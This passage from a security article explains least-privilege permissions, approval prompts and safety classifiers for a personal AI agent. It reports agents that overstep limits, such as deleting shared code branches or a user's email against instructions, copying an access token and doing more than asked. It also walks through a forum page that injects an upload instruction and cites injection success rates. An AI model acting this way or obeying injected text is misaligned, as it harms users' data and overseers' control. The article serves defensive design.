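| Owner's phone | Yes | Yes | One shared folder | In a sandbox | No | No | No |
| Colleague | Own work only | Yes | Own workspace | In own sandbox | No | No | No |
| Scheduled job | No | No | Invoices folder, read-only | One fixed script | No | No | No |
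| Sub-agent | No | No | Those passed to it | No | No | No | No |
| Web content | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

In this table, "reading a file" means having the agent read it, and "elevation" means gaining extra privileges briefly for a specific job. OpenClaw's scopes cover part of the table, and sandbox settings and operating-system accounts must cover the rest. Nobody has tested the design as a whole, though there is evidence for many of its parts.

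The owner's everyday identity has no standing power to approve devices or change policy. The agent works under this identity while it reads text from strangers, who could otherwise trick it into using that power.

The phone can start work because that is most of what an owner wants from it away from home. A thief with the unlocked phone could set the agent to work on the shared folder and read past conversations, but could not run commands on the Mac or add another device.

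The colleague gets a shell because without one the agent could do little with a spreadsheet except describe it. The shell runs in a sandbox that holds only the colleague's own files.

The scheduled job adds up new invoices every night, when nobody is awake to answer a prompt, so it needs lasting access to the invoices folder. To make up for this, it has no network connection and can't start other jobs, which might keep running after the owner cancelled the original.

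A sub-agent's row lists the most access it can receive. A sub-agent working for the colleague gets no access to invoices, because the main agent has none to pass on. Web content has a row as a reminder that a page may supply facts for a summary but must not determine which file, recipient or command the agent uses.

### Order of construction

The owner can build this in seven steps:

1. **Separate what must not mix.** The gateway runs under its own account on the laptop, and the agent's tools run in a sandbox that can't reach the gateway's files. On the Mac, the accounting program moves to a second account with no saved logins, so an agent controlling that screen finds no open bank session. The colleague shares the gateway only because the owner trusts the colleague not to attack it. Anyone else gets a separate gateway, preferably on another machine.
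2. **Identify each person and device.** Every device has its own key and every person a login. The scheduled job gets an identity too. After ClawJacked, the owner should not accept a local address as proof of anything, and should keep one long random password for recovery only.
3. **Start with no powers.** The owner turns off all device commands, tools and outgoing connections, then adds back what the table allows. Silverlock recommends enforcing the limits both in the software that handles tool calls and on the network, so that a bug in one does not defeat both.
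4. **Keep administration apart from daily use.** The owner approves devices and edits policy under a second identity, and never gives the agent work under it.
5. **Make elevation short.** The second identity requires a password the agent doesn't know, and its powers lapse after ten minutes. OpenClaw stores approved scopes with the device, so an owner who widens a device's scopes there has to remember to narrow them again.
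6. **Bind each approval to an exact action.** It covers one command on one device for one run, and works once.
7. **Keep a log and practise revocation.** The log belongs where the agent can't edit it.

Separation comes first because an agent that can edit the gateway's files could undo everything else.

A useful log ties each action to a task and a person. Silverlock also wants it to distinguish reading from changing or deleting, since an agent that read ten thousand records poses a different problem from one that altered them. The software that enforces the limits should write the entries, because anyone who misleads the model can also distort its account of what it did. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents that produces such records, and its list of threats includes a failure that nobody can trace to a particular tool call. Only 20% of the 203 developers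 surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) said they log or audit what their agents do.

The design must also handle dangerous combinations, such as an agent that has read the invoices and can connect to any website. Silverlock uses a "Trust Ratchet", which removes powers during a task and never restores them. The policy lists in advance which events trigger the ratchet. When the agent asks for a protected file, the software holds back the contents until every enforcement point has adopted the tighter limits.

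The owner could use two such rules. A run loses its outgoing connections once it has read a private file, and it can no longer request commands outside the sandbox once it has read a web page. Both rules will sometimes block legitimate work. For instance, an owner who wants the agent to follow installation instructions from a website would have to read the instructions and then start a new task that states the exact command.

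### Two requests

Take first a request that should succeed. The owner, at the keyboard, asks the agent to delete last year's exports from the Mac.

1. The owner's browser connects with its own key. The gateway gives it the everyday scopes, without admin, and ties the run to the owner.
2. The agent proposes a command that deletes the folder "exports/2025". The run has no standing right to use the Mac's shell, so the gateway asks the owner.
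3. The prompt gives the Mac's name, the folder's full path, the number of files inside and the date of the last backup. The owner agrees.
4. The Mac finds that the command matches the approval exactly, and runs it.
5. The log records the command, the approval and the result. If the agent then decides to tidy up "exports/2024" as well, it has to ask again.

Later the owner asks why an export file won't open, and picks that file for the task.

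1. The request comes from the owner's own browser again, so the checks on identity and role all pass.
2. The agent searches the web and opens a forum page. The page tells it to upload damaged exports to a "repair" site. Because the run has now read a web page, it can no longer ask for commands outside the sandbox.
3. The agent opens the export file. The software closes the run's outgoing connections before it releases the contents.
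4. The misled model tries to upload the file from the sandbox, and the connection fails. It then asks to run the same upload on the Mac, and the gateway refuses without showing the owner a prompt.
5. The agent reports that it could not upload the file. The log shows which page it had read.

The second attempt in step 4 is realistic. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents are designed to try alternative paths after a refusal. The page could still lead the agent to recommend the repair site, and the owner might then upload the file by hand.

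### What people do with permission prompts

The gateway's refusal of the upload was safer than asking the owner about it, because people are poor at spotting a dangerous request among routine ones. The best figures on this are about Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6%). Their detection rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

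Auto mode, which uses a classifier model to decide whether to block actions, caught 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It allowed only six of the commands that people refused. If a person had also checked everything the classifier allowed, the total would have risen to 89.6%.

These results need some caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code and was arguing for the classifier. The testers had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless, though they also knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different kinds of work.

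Independent research also found that people often approve actions without close review. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often did this for at least one type of action. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not significantly less likely to say so than everyone else (61% against 67%). Those who knew of a security incident were more likely to say so than those who didn't (70% against 43%). These figures are self-reported, come from a sample that does not represent all developers, and don't show how often anyone approved something harmful.

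Prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear what it would do to the files. A prompt that gives the number of files and the date of the last backup at least describes the effect.

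*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether writing rules in advance protects users better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only the actions that a model had not already allowed. The third wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

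| Result | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, in seconds | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected. They put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they saw. The "never" rules blocked all 31 excess actions they covered. Yan added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, and its difference from the model-review group was not reliable after statistical correction. Still, the result suggests that a deployer should settle the worst cases in advance instead of leaving each user to choose "ask".

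Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 actions to consider, each described in plain language, and no other work to finish. Their results are consistent with using prompts rarely and writing them clearly. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so a rare prompt can't be the only barrier.

People also switch prompts off when there are too many. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and almost half of active command-line users have written standing rules for shell commands. Many of those rules cover a whole programming language such as Python, which amounts to permission to run anything.

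A classifier can replace most prompts, but it also makes mistakes. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the text the agent has read, so instructions on a hostile page can't reach it directly. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The owner should therefore let a classifier block actions that the limits in the table allow, but never let it widen those limits.

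### When a broad mode is enough

Coding agents usually offer a few broad permission modes instead of a table like the owner's. Three modes are common, though their names vary between products.

| Mode | What the agent may do | Where it is enough | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files and answer questions | Explaining material that contains no secrets | Leaks, if the agent also has a network connection |
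| Workspace write | Change files and run commands within one folder | One person's project, with backups | Unwanted changes inside the folder |
| Full access | Anything its account can do | A disposable machine with copies of the data | Everything the account can reach |

A mode limits where the agent can act, but not for what purpose. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. Undoing the extra changes may take a few minutes in a project with a complete change history, but the damage could be much greater in a folder that holds the only copy of the invoices.

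The choice of mode can matter a good deal. In a study that Anthropic commissioned and reported, Trajectory Labs tested agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's coding agent Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with automatic review. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time with permission checks bypassed and never in auto mode, so most of their resistance came from the models rather than the mode. OpenAI has since updated its automatic review. Results against prepared attacks also don't show how a model would do against someone who studied it for weaknesses.

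For a programmer working alone on a backed-up project without secrets, workspace-write access with the network turned off is probably enough. The finer design is worth the trouble once a second person uses the agent or the agent can reach another device. It also helps when the agent works unattended on private data, because no one is watching for mistakes.

An owner who shares the agent with nobody can do without part of this design. There is no colleague to keep out, and the owner already has every right over the machine, so named roles, guest sandboxes and the company login are unnecessary.

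But trusting the owner doesn't make the web pages trustworthy, and it doesn't stop the agent from misunderstanding an honest request. In two cases from Anthropic's internal incident log, neither involving an attacker, one agent deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, and another copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Yan mentions a safety researcher whose agent began deleting her real email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. A lone owner therefore still needs the sandbox, the separate administrator identity, the limits on outgoing connections and a log.

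### What NIST and OWASP ask for

Official guidance on agents' permissions so far consists mostly of questions. In February, the American standards agency NIST published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The draft describes a possible project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover, among other things, telling agents apart from people, linking each agent to the user it acts for, logging its actions and tracking where its data came from.

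Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are hard to predict, and how to tie a person's approval to the agent that acts on it. They don't yet recommend answers. The project would start with companies, where administrators have more control, and might cover individuals' agents later.

According to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a demonstration project. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI". The page links to a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. Deployers can use the paper as a list of decisions to make, but they can't yet claim to comply with it.

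The Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, includes "identity and privilege abuse". Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes this as exploiting delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, one common pattern is a powerful agent that gives its full access to a helper with a narrow job. Another is an agent that keeps a login in its memory, where a later session can misuse it.

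Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises the remedies as short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a policy check on every action and a separate identity for each agent. Aikido and PointGuard AI sell security products, but this advice closely matches what the research prototypes do. The owner's design follows most of it. The main exception is the scheduled job's lasting access to the invoices, which is a reason to keep that job so limited in other ways.

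### Measuring least privilege

An owner can't judge the design by counting blocked attacks, because there may be none to block for months. The costs need measuring too:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Legitimate actions refused ÷ legitimate actions attempted | Grants are too narrow, or a check is faulty |
| Prompts per task | Approval requests ÷ tasks | People will stop reading them |
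| Unused grants | Grants that no task used ÷ all grants | Grants are too wide |
| Time to revoke | Time from the decision to revoke until the last action that still succeeds | Old tokens or queued jobs are still active |

Wrongful refusals add up over a long task. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls, as Anthropic's classifier did, and each call is independent, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a task of 200 calls is

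1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

Whether that matters depends on what happens after a refusal. Claude Code instructs the agent to look for a safer approach, and escalates to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A refusal that ended the task would do much more harm. Iyer and Babu therefore also count the tasks that fail because the agent wasn't given a tool it needed and could properly have had.

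Silverlock proposes a regular review of unused permissions. If many successful tasks have never used a permission, the software suggests removing it. If the same refusal keeps occurring in failed tasks, the software suggests adding the permission. A person decides in both cases, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked normal, and a permission nobody has used for a year may exist for emergencies. Any change applies only to later tasks, so an agent can't gain permissions for its current task by arguing for them.

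It is easy to underestimate how long revocation takes without testing it. The owner can remove the phone, then try its old token and check whether work it had queued still runs. If revocation takes ten minutes, an agent that makes a call every five seconds can make 120 calls in that time. Deployers could also copy Anthropic's experiment and occasionally send a harmless imitation of a dangerous prompt to check whether anyone still reads the prompts.

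These measures also help address the complaint that tight grants leave an agent too restricted to be useful. The complaint has some basis. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new power, and AgentCap's policies reduced task completion by a few percentage points. However, the owner's design puts most of its limits outside the sandbox, and inside it the agent can write and run any program on the files it has.

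Limits may also encourage people to delegate more. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses developers asked for agents whose actions people could limit, observe or reverse.

Open-ended requests remain the hardest case because an owner who says "sort out my accounts" can't list the necessary files in advance. The agent could first read only file names and propose a plan that includes the files and commands it expects to need. The owner would then grant those for a second run. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. They may have rejected some plans for being poor rather than unsafe, but the gap suggests that people read a plan more carefully than repeated permission requests.
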